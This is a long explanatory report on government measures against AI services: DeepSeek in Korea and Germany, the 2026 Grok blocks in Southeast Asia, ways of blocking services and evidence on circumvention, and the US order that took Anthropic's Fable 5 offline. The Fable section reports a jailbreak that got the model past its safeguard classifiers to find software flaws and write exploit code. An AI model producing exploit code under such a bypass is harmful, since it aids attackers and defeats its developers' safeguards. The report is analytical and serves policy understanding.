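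The PIPC also recommended that DeepSeek have the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine destroyed, obtain proper consent for future transfers abroad, and update its Korean privacy policy. If a company accepts such recommendations within 10 days, they carry the same weight as an official correction order, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The app returned to Korean stores in late April, after about two months. By then DeepSeek had met only some of the demands, according to *Privacy violations*, a summary of the case by the civil-society project CADE.

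South Korea used the milder measure and achieved more with it. Its demands were also easier to meet. The PIPC wanted DeepSeek to tell users about data transfers to China, get their consent, and stop passing whole prompts to another company without good reason. It did not insist that Koreans' data stay out of China, so DeepSeek could comply without changing its service much.

### Germany turns to the app stores

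The Berlin data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to comply with EU rules on sending personal data abroad, which is much harder. These rules allow a company to send personal data to a country such as China only if the data will have protection essentially equivalent to that in Europe. Chinese authorities have wide powers to demand data from Chinese companies, and DeepSeek cannot remove those powers by contract.

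On 6 May 2025 the commissioner told DeepSeek to meet the legal requirements for the transfers, stop them, or take its apps out of the German stores. The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores* reports that the commissioner considered DeepSeek bound by the GDPR, despite it having no branch in the EU, because the app was available in German and aimed at users in Germany. DeepSeek's position is weaker than Clearview's because DeepSeek was plainly offering Europeans a service.

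DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both companies run their European app stores through subsidiaries in Ireland, so European regulators can act against them far more easily than against a company in Hangzhou.

Article 16 lets anyone, including an ordinary user, notify a platform of illegal content, and the platform must then make its own decision. It does not let an authority order a removal. Platforms have a reason to act on notices because, although they are normally not liable for what others put on them, they can lose that protection if they know about illegal content and leave it up. A notice counts as knowledge only if a careful platform could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination.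 This is easy to see with a counterfeit handbag, but specialists need months to determine whether Chinese law gives Germans' data adequate protection, so Apple and Google had a respectable reason to do nothing.

Google said at the time that it was reviewing the notice. Neither company appears to have announced a removal since. Delisting the app would still have left DeepSeek's website open to everyone.

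Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that such notices make Apple and Google judge complicated data protection disputes, and that an app could become illegal in one EU country while remaining available in another. The concern is fair, because app stores have a commercial interest in which apps succeed and, unlike regulators, don't have to hear the developer's side. In Britain, Ofcom has to persuade a court before an app store must act, which is slower but leaves the decision to someone impartial. The Berlin commissioner had no comparable route, and a fine against DeepSeek might have gone unpaid, like Clearview's.

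App stores can help enforce orders against DeepSeek, which needs them to find new users, but they would not help against Clearview, because all it needs from Europeans is photographs that are already online.

### Why the orders did not cover DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek had published R1's weights, and by the end of January 2025 Microsoft and Amazon were offering the model on their cloud services. The search company Perplexity ran it in American and European data centres, and later retrained a copy to answer questions the original avoided because they are politically sensitive in China. The full model needs several expensive processors, but DeepSeek also released smaller models, trained on R1's answers, that run on a laptop.

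None of the three authorities tried to stop this. The Garante's order covered two named companies' processing of Italians' data "within the DeepSeek service". The Berlin notices concerned DeepSeek's apps and their transfers to China, and the PIPC's recommendations concerned DeepSeek's own handling of data. The weights cannot send anything to China by themselves, and when someone uses R1 on Microsoft's servers, the conversation goes to Microsoft.

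That kind of substitution is a success for an authority worried about users' conversations reaching China. It is even better if the new host has a European office, as Microsoft does, because users then move from a company that denies being subject to European law to one that answers to a European regulator.

A more ordinary weakness of the orders was that people could still use the original service. A company with technical staff could easily move to another host, but someone who had installed the free app for homework help was more likely to keep using it or open the website, and their conversations still went to China.

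Some data protection problems remain when other companies host R1. The Garante had asked DeepSeek what personal data it used for training, and if that training was unlawful, every copy of the weights is a product of it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that a company using someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. Authorities could therefore question European hosts about R1, even if DeepSeek never answers. Such an inquiry into the published weights would be a different case from the ones regulators brought in 2025.

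### Bans on government devices

Several governments also barred DeepSeek from their own equipment. At the end of January 2025, Taiwan told public bodies not to use it and Texas banned it from state devices. In February, Australia ordered federal departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and block access to its web services. CADE describes the restrictions in the United States, Taiwan and Australia as similar to South Korea's, but South Korea halted downloads by the public, while these restrictions cover governments' own use.

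A government that bans DeepSeek from its own devices is acting as an employer, so it needs neither jurisdiction over the company nor proof that the company broke a law. Its technicians can remove the app and block the website without an app store's cooperation. It can also act on a suspicion of espionage that it could not prove in court. Compliance is likely to be high on office computers, though a civil servant can still paste a work document into DeepSeek on a private phone.

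South Korea used both kinds of restriction. In early February, before the app was removed from app stores, the defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked DeepSeek on their work computers, while the PIPC dealt with the company on behalf of the public. A ministry can reasonably decide that no privacy policy would make DeepSeek safe for diplomatic papers, even if the regulator allows public downloads again.

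## The blocks on Grok in 2026 and how national blocks are circumvented

A government that can't compel a foreign company to act can still order local internet providers to block its service. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok this way. People were using the chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children. All three countries restored access within about three weeks, after xAI and its social network, X, promised stronger safeguards.

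### The blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

People could use Grok through its own website and app, or inside X, where they could ask it to alter photographs posted by others. *Ireland launches data protection probe into Grok's deepfakes* (Kapoor, 2026) dates the uproar to January, when a Paris-based non-profit found that Grok was creating sexualised images of real people. On 8 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, who could still use it to humiliate people. The restriction drew more criticism, according to The Star's *Indonesia temporarily bans Grok amid efforts to bolster child protection* (2026).

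| Country | Date of block | Law cited | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, on private online services | 1 February, on X's written commitment |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, on obscene and offensive content | After nearly two weeks, when X confirmed that it had added safeguards |
| Philippines | 16 January | Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 and Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 | 21 January, after commitments and a technical assessment |

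The Indonesian regulation requires online services to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). The word "facilitate" makes the regulation well suited to a tool that produces pictures on request and need not store them.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, first tried warnings, sending notices on 3 and 8 January that demanded technical controls and moderation, as Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026) records. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The MCMC rejected them because they did not address the risks in the tool's design, according to SoyaCincau's *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement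 safeguards* (2026). The objection was sound, because users can report an image only after it has been made, when other people may already have copied it, whereas xAI could make Grok refuse the request.

The Philippine technology department asked the telecommunications regulator to block Grok within 24 hours. NewsBytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) gives the cybercrime act as the legal basis, while FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* reports that the department's secretary, Henry Aguda, relied on the child pornography act, which would not cover images of adults.

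All three measures were suspensions. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the authorities promised to restore access once the companies complied with local law and improved their safeguards.

All three governments could act within days because they already had the means to block online content. Indonesia's ministry blocked more than 2.7 million items of "negative content" in 2025, about three-quarters of them related to gambling, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). Governments can also use these means to silence critics. In June 2022 the Philippine regulator that later blocked Grok blocked more than two dozen websites, including the independent news site Bulatlat, over alleged links to communist groups. Global Voices' *Red-tagged independent media blocked in Philippine internet back online* (2022)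 reports that Bulatlat stayed blocked until late August, after a judge had halted the measure.

### What X changed

xAI said it had stopped the Grok account on X, worldwide, from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said it would restrict some image generation by location, depending on local law. The Philippine cybercrime centre announced something much broader. In Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), the centre says Grok's developer had told it that the platform "will no longer use any content manipulation".

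These two accounts are hard to reconcile, because a ban on editing people into bikinis still allows most image editing. xAI's worldwide change also applied to the Grok account on X, while Philippine internet providers had blocked the separate Grok app and website.

Malaysia lifted its block after X confirmed that the required measures were in place. Bernama (2026), the national news agency, reported that the authorities would keep monitoring the service. Indonesia lifted its block later, after accepting a written commitment from X. According to APSN (2026), Alexander Sabar, a senior official at the ministry, said that X had introduced several "layered" measures, which the ministry would continue to verify. RRI's *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026) adds that the ministry could review the decision at any time.

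Only the Philippines is known to have carried out a technical assessment before it restored access, as reported in NewsBytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). None of the three governments appears to have published a test of whether the images stopped. They could have run one cheaply by asking Grok, in many wordings, to undress photographs of consenting adults before and after the changes. In Italy, anyone could check whether OpenAI had put a privacy notice on its website. A model's refusals are harder to check because they can depend on how the user words the request, and the company can change them at any time without telling anyone.

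### Investigations without a block

Other authorities left Grok online while they investigated. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reported that Britain began an investigation on 12 January. The European Commission and California's attorney general opened their own later that month. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into whether X had broken data protection law when Grok created the images and X published them.

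These authorities had other ways to pressure X. The Commission, for example, can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act. Malaysia's regulator appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings, but a lawsuit might take years to affect X, while a block would affect it immediately.

xAI's change to the Grok account applied worldwide, so people in Britain and California benefited from it without losing the service. This does not show that the blocks were unnecessary, because xAI was under pressure from both groups of governments at the same time. Nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

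### Ireland's requests to X

Ireland's data protection regulator is the lead regulator for X in Europe because X's European company is based there. In an earlier dispute over training data, it made X stop training Grok on European users' public posts, without blocking Grok itself. In August 2024 the regulator used, for the first time, its power to ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when people's rights need urgent protection.

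Before the court made an order, X agreed to suspend its use of personal data from posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September X made that undertaking permanent, and the court struck out the case.

X had already used some of the data before the agreement. The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, remarked that X had introduced its safeguards months after the processing began and had not given them to all users at once. The Data Protection Commission (2024) also quotes her as understanding that the data was being used to train Grok. Neither of the regulator's announcements mentions deleting or retraining a model. In April 2025 the regulator opened another inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok (Law Society of Ireland, *AI training comes under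 DPC scrutiny*).

In November 2026 the Irish regulator asked X to stop training models on information about other people that it had gathered through Grok Bot, an AI agent. The request was enough, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. On 4 December the Data Protection Commission announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train their models on private messages.

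Users cannot get round a restriction of this kind, because only the company has to change what it does. They also keep the service. But compliance is harder to check than with a website block, because outsiders cannot see what goes into a training run. The regulator therefore depends on the company's honesty or on its own power to inspect. Such a restriction would also have done little about the sexualised images, because the problem there was Grok's output.

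### How authorities and companies block a service

There are five common methods, and Malaysia's block shows how much depends on the choice between them.

**Domain-name blocking** is the cheapest method. When someone types in grok.com, their device looks up the site's numerical address on a directory server, usually run by their internet provider. The provider can set that server to return no address, or the address of a warning page. This stops people who don't change their settings, but others can switch to a directory server run by a company such as Google or Cloudflare, which takes a minute or two on most phones. In September 2024 Malaysia's regulator told internet providers to redirect requests meant for these outside servers to their own, but the government dropped the plan within days after an outcry.

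A domain-name block covers everything at that name, so blocking grok.com to prevent fake nudes also stops a student from asking Grok about chemistry. It does not affect Grok inside X, which uses X's own domain. Malaysians could still use Grok there, although the regulator described its order as a restriction on the Grok application on X. The same happened in the Philippines, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026). The blocks covered the places where people could make images privately, but X, where the images spread most publicly, stayed open. To close this gap, either government would have had to block the whole social network.

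With **address blocking**, the internet provider discards traffic to the service's numerical addresses, so choosing another directory no longer helps. However, the service can move to new addresses, and unrelated websites often share the old ones. In 2018 Russia blocked millions of Amazon and Google addresses to try to stop the messaging app Telegram. The block disrupted many other services, and Telegram largely kept working.

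A VPN defeats both methods. It encrypts the user's traffic and relays it through a server elsewhere, so the internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. Malaysians could reach Grok's website this way throughout the block. A government could try to ban VPNs too, and *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that lawmakers in some places are discussing it. But employees commonly use VPNs to connect to their employers' systems, so a ban would do a lot of damage to people who don't use Grok.

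**Geoblocking** is more precise than blocking by internet providers, because the company can see what each user is asking for. X could have switched off image editing for Malaysia alone, both inside X and in the separate app, and left the rest of Grok running. An internet provider cannot do this, because encryption hides the content of the traffic. But geoblocking needs the company's cooperation, and VPNs defeat it too unless the company checks for them. It can also shut out foreign visitors to the country and people elsewhere whose employer routes their traffic through it.

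**Delisting** an app from an app store prevents new downloads there, but users can still go to the website, change the country of their app store account or, on Android phones, install the app from another source. Delisting can also deprive existing users of security updates. Removing the X app because of Grok would have been far too broad, for the same reason as blocking X's domain.

**Account and identity checks** apply to the person rather than the connection. A company may ask for a local phone number, a payment card, an identity document or a selfie. If it checks every user worldwide, a VPN alone won't get around the check, and people have to borrow or buy an account that has already passed. If it checks only users in certain countries, people can avoid the check by using a VPN to appear to be elsewhere. Few companies seem to look for VPNs. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca,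 Carminati and Longari, 2026) found that only one of 154 adult websites appeared to detect them. The checks also exclude people who lack the right documents or reasonably prefer not to hand them over.

All five methods control who can use a service from a given country, so none of them protects a woman in Kuala Lumpur from a man in London who uses Grok to edit her photograph and posts the result on X. Only a worldwide change to Grok could do that, and the best argument for Malaysia's block is that it might have pushed xAI to make that change.

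### ChatGPT use in countries where OpenAI does not offer it

The blocks on Grok were short, and nobody appears to have measured how many people circumvented them. OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT provide better evidence because they have lasted for years. The company does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries, and early users needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country.

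Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific writing. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts from before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. They applied the classifier to preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. By August 2023, it detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% of those from countries with legal access to ChatGPT.

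The researchers also compared preprints whose authors all lacked legal access with the rest, adjusting for subject and month. The table shows the difference in percentage points, and a positive number means more use where OpenAI did not allow it.

| Preprints compared | 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023 | 30 November 2022 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and related fields | −2.1 | +2.2 |
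| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 | +2.2 |

None of the differences in the early period is statistically significant. Bao and colleagues call these ten weeks the clean period because ChatGPT was then the only major public chatbot. But the classifier flagged only a slightly larger share of preprints in this period than the 2–4% it flagged among those written before ChatGPT existed. With so little real use to detect, even a perfectly effective restriction would have been hard to see.

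The evidence from the longer period is more convincing. Other chatbots were available by then, but about 90% of Google searches for such tools were still for ChatGPT, and its American rivals mostly excluded the same countries. The gap also appeared before the Chinese company Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public at the end of August 2023.

Differences in demand are harder to account for. Scientists who must publish in a foreign language have more reason to want ChatGPT, so use in China might have been higher still without the restriction. The comparison within Asia is meant to address this, but more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China. It therefore mainly compares China with its neighbours, whose scientists may differ from China's in how well they write English and how much pressure they face to publish.

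The study therefore shows that the restriction did not keep use low, but it does not show that the restriction had no effect. Scientists may also be better than most people at getting around such a block. They did not need much skill, though, because sellers soon offered ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers. OpenAI tightened its blocking in July 2024 because it kept detecting traffic from China.

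### Evidence from age-check laws

Since 2023, 25 American states have required adult websites to check their visitors' ages. Some of the largest, including Pornhub, responded by shutting out everyone in those states, which makes the laws a useful test of geoblocking. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, used data on individual people's browsing. It divides every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions roughly as follows:

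- 50 hours were on sites that ignored the law and stayed open.
- 30 hours continued on the closed sites through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from the closed sites to others.
- 10 hours disappeared.

So about three-fifths of the time people had spent on the closed sites continued through VPNs, and another fifth went elsewhere. Because these figures measure hours and heavy users have the most reason to get a VPN, the share of visitors who gave up was probably larger than a fifth. A government that wants to discourage casual misuse would count those visitors as a success.

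Other studies use Google searches. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared states that had passed age-verification laws with synthetic versions of those states, as economists had done for Italy. Three months after the laws, searches for the largest site that complied were down by 51%, and searches for the largest one that did not were up by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs also rose. The Phoenix Center (2025), an American think tank, found that the rise in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks, while searches for free pornography showed no sign of falling back.

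Britain has figures on VPN use as well as on searches for VPNs. Its age checks became compulsory on 25 July 2025. The Independent (2025), citing the regulator Ofcom, reports that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 in November. Pornhub's British visitors fell by 31% between July and August, but some may have kept visiting through a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. The 31% fall may therefore overstate the law's effect.

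### What VPN searches cannot prove

The rise in VPN searches, like the one during Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, does not necessarily mean that more people used a VPN to reach the blocked service. A ban puts VPNs in the news, and some people search for the term because they have just read it. Google's figures are also relative, so a doubling from a very low level may involve few people. The figures do not include searchers' ages, which is a serious gap when the law is meant to protect children.

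Searches can also understate circumvention. People have no need to search for a VPN if they already have one or if they change their directory server instead. Most people have to find a VPN only once, so the decline in searches after 20 weeks could mean that they had lost interest or that they already had a VPN.

Browsing records are better evidence because they show which sites people visited. xAI could provide even better evidence by counting the accounts that connected from Malaysia on 10 January and appeared to be in Singapore two days later, though some of those users would actually have travelled there.

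## The American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone. Users could not get around the shutdown with a VPN, which had been enough to reach Grok's website from Malaysia in January. The department lifted the controls after 18 days of negotiation, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

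### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the public version, and its safeguards were meant to prevent ordinary users from using those abilities.

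| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
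| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

A few websites gave 18 June as the date of Fable 5's return, but Anthropic's own post contradicts them.

Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, invited developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments of frontier models. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, as Mills (2026) notes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Ten days later Anthropic needed a licence, which was formally compatible with the order because Fable 5 was already on the market. Still, the order had given developers little reason to expect the letter.

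Accounts of 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at the company says the government called at 1 pm, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

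Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so the threat was credible. Like Cruise, it complied within hours.

The 26 June exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It extended to their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but only for Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

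### Two accounts of the weakness

Both sides agree that the order followed a warning about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one in Fable 5, and the government learned of their report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose from a crisis there. This gives its warning some weight, though warning about a jailbreak is different from asking for a shutdown.

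David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account on X the next day. He said that the jailbreak bypassed the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, but he refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said that the government then acted "reluctantly". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

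Anthropic called the finding narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

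These results are significant evidence, and they are more specific than anything the government has published. But Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests itself. The tests also covered only what Amazon had demonstrated, while the government feared what someone else might achieve by taking the same technique further.

Anthropic's answer to that fear was that Amazon's technique had got only into a safety margin around the dangerous requests. Its safeguards use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. For Fable 5, Anthropic created the margin by setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless too. Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,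 the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view fairly, the department's experts were less worried than its secretary.

Some outsiders sided with Anthropic. A security researcher who had seen Amazon's work called it defensive research rather than a jailbreak, and a group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government asking it to reverse the order, according to Hoefer (2026) in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*.

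Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, so that part of Sacks's account seems right. It is harder to establish whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw. The answer may depend on timing, because Anthropic built a fix during the following two weeks but could hardly have built one in the 90 minutes that its source described.

Neither account explains why the order covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards did not affect it. One possible reason is a report from a single anonymous source that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer notes that Anthropic says the government never raised this with the company.

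Anthropic and the administration both had reasons to slant their accounts. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Sacks had publicly accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation, and the administration was already fighting it in court over the military's use of its models. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. Critics took this as a sign of vindictiveness, but it would also be consistent with the government having received a warning about one model and responded only to that.

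### The letter and the powers it cited

American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes lists of the items that need a licence, but it can also tell one company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and BIS has often used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

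Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* makes the fair point that the department had issued letters like this before, but never one so broad. Earlier letters concerned dealings with particular foreign parties, while this one covered every foreign national in the world. The article's suggestion that the department was using its powers over weapons of mass destruction was a guess, made before the letter was public. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two other provisions.

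15 C.F.R. 744.22 lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick asserted such a risk, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but gave no facts to support it. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear some basis. But the firm objects that nobody had used this power before to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

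The order did not cover Americans or foreigners with permanent residence in the United States, whom export law does not count as foreign persons. The department could reply that only a wide order would stop Russian intelligence officers, because they do not open accounts in their own names, but those officers could just as easily borrow an American's account.

Lutnick also relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the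 law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports, so the order depended on there being one. Sending an item out of the country is an export. The regulations also count a "deemed export", which occurs when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick used both kinds because he wanted the order to cover foreigners inside and outside the United States.

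Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, distinguished three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when someone uses Fable 5, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who handle them.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items, among them some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might qualify.
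- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order in fact stopped, and Rozenshtein thought it far from clear that access counts as an export.

He concluded that the government had a plausible legal framework and that the facts were murky. The framework looked weaker once the letter was public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick named the two models in his letter but did not specify a kind of answer or identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. The theory about dangerous answers might have supported a narrower order, but not this one.

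That leaves access to the model, but a user who types a question and receives an answer never sees the weights, design or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as not an export if the company did not hand over technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

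The department's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. If answers can transfer a model's abilities to a rival, access resembles a slow form of release. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code, and a computer turns it into object code that people can barely read. An engineer can recover source code from object code with enough effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, so the drafters evidently tolerated some risk of copying.

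The analogy is imperfect because copying a model's abilities through distillation may be more practical than recovering source code through reverse engineering. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so the risk of it is a good reason to limit suspicious bulk use but not to stop a Canadian accountant from asking about a spreadsheet.

The essay also suggests, less convincingly, that Anthropic could plausibly rely on the regulations' exemption for software that a company has disseminated widely. Anthropic had offered access to Fable 5 but had never distributed the model. It would be awkward for the company to argue both that offering access does not release a model and that offering access has already disseminated it.

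BIS's public control list still formally had a category for model weights in June 2026. The essay also says that BIS could not have listed the models because it had rescinded this category in May 2025, but BIS announced then only that it would not enforce the rule that created it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the category on 19 November 2026. Using the category would have embarrassed an administration that had denounced the rule, and it would still have covered only the weights.

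With the November rule, BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from remotely renting large amounts of American computing power in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence to ship the chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them for such customers. Shipping a chip is an ordinary export, so BIS did not have to argue that renting one over the internet is an export too. This may only be careful drafting, but the department might have written a simpler rule if it were confident in the theory behind the June letter.

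Sanctions law would not have solved the problem. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under its sanctions powers, but the statute that grants those powers protects "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers. On the published arguments, the department could probably have barred foreign employees from handling the weights, but the part of the order that shut out the public had the weakest legal support.

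### Legion's lawsuit and the bill in Congress

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The American company makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and block its enforcement. It argued mainly that the department had exceeded its powers, and also that Fable 5's answers were protected informational materials.

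Legion had few other arguments available because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency's reasoning. A challenger therefore has to show that the agency had no power to act or breached the Constitution, not just that it acted rashly or on poor evidence.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. American federal courts generally do not decide disputes that are already over, so a short suspension can escape review. If the department sent a similar letter, its legality would be just as uncertain.

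Congress could settle part of the question. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control a foreign person's remote use of an item over a network. Its sponsors were thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips, but Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that BIS would choose which items to cover. A companion bill was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July and does not appear to have passed since.

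Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The old BIS opinions are better evidence, because BIS wrote them itself and now claims the power.

### What Anthropic had to do

Lutnick's letter of 12 June set no condition for lifting the licence requirement, which applied "until further notice". Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences in the meantime, but that was useless for a product with users worldwide. The next day, Sacks said on X that the government wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. By comparison, Italy's Garante sent OpenAI a written list of nine conditions 12 days after its order.

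Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. That met the condition Sacks had stated. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic also agreed, as part of the final settlement, to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

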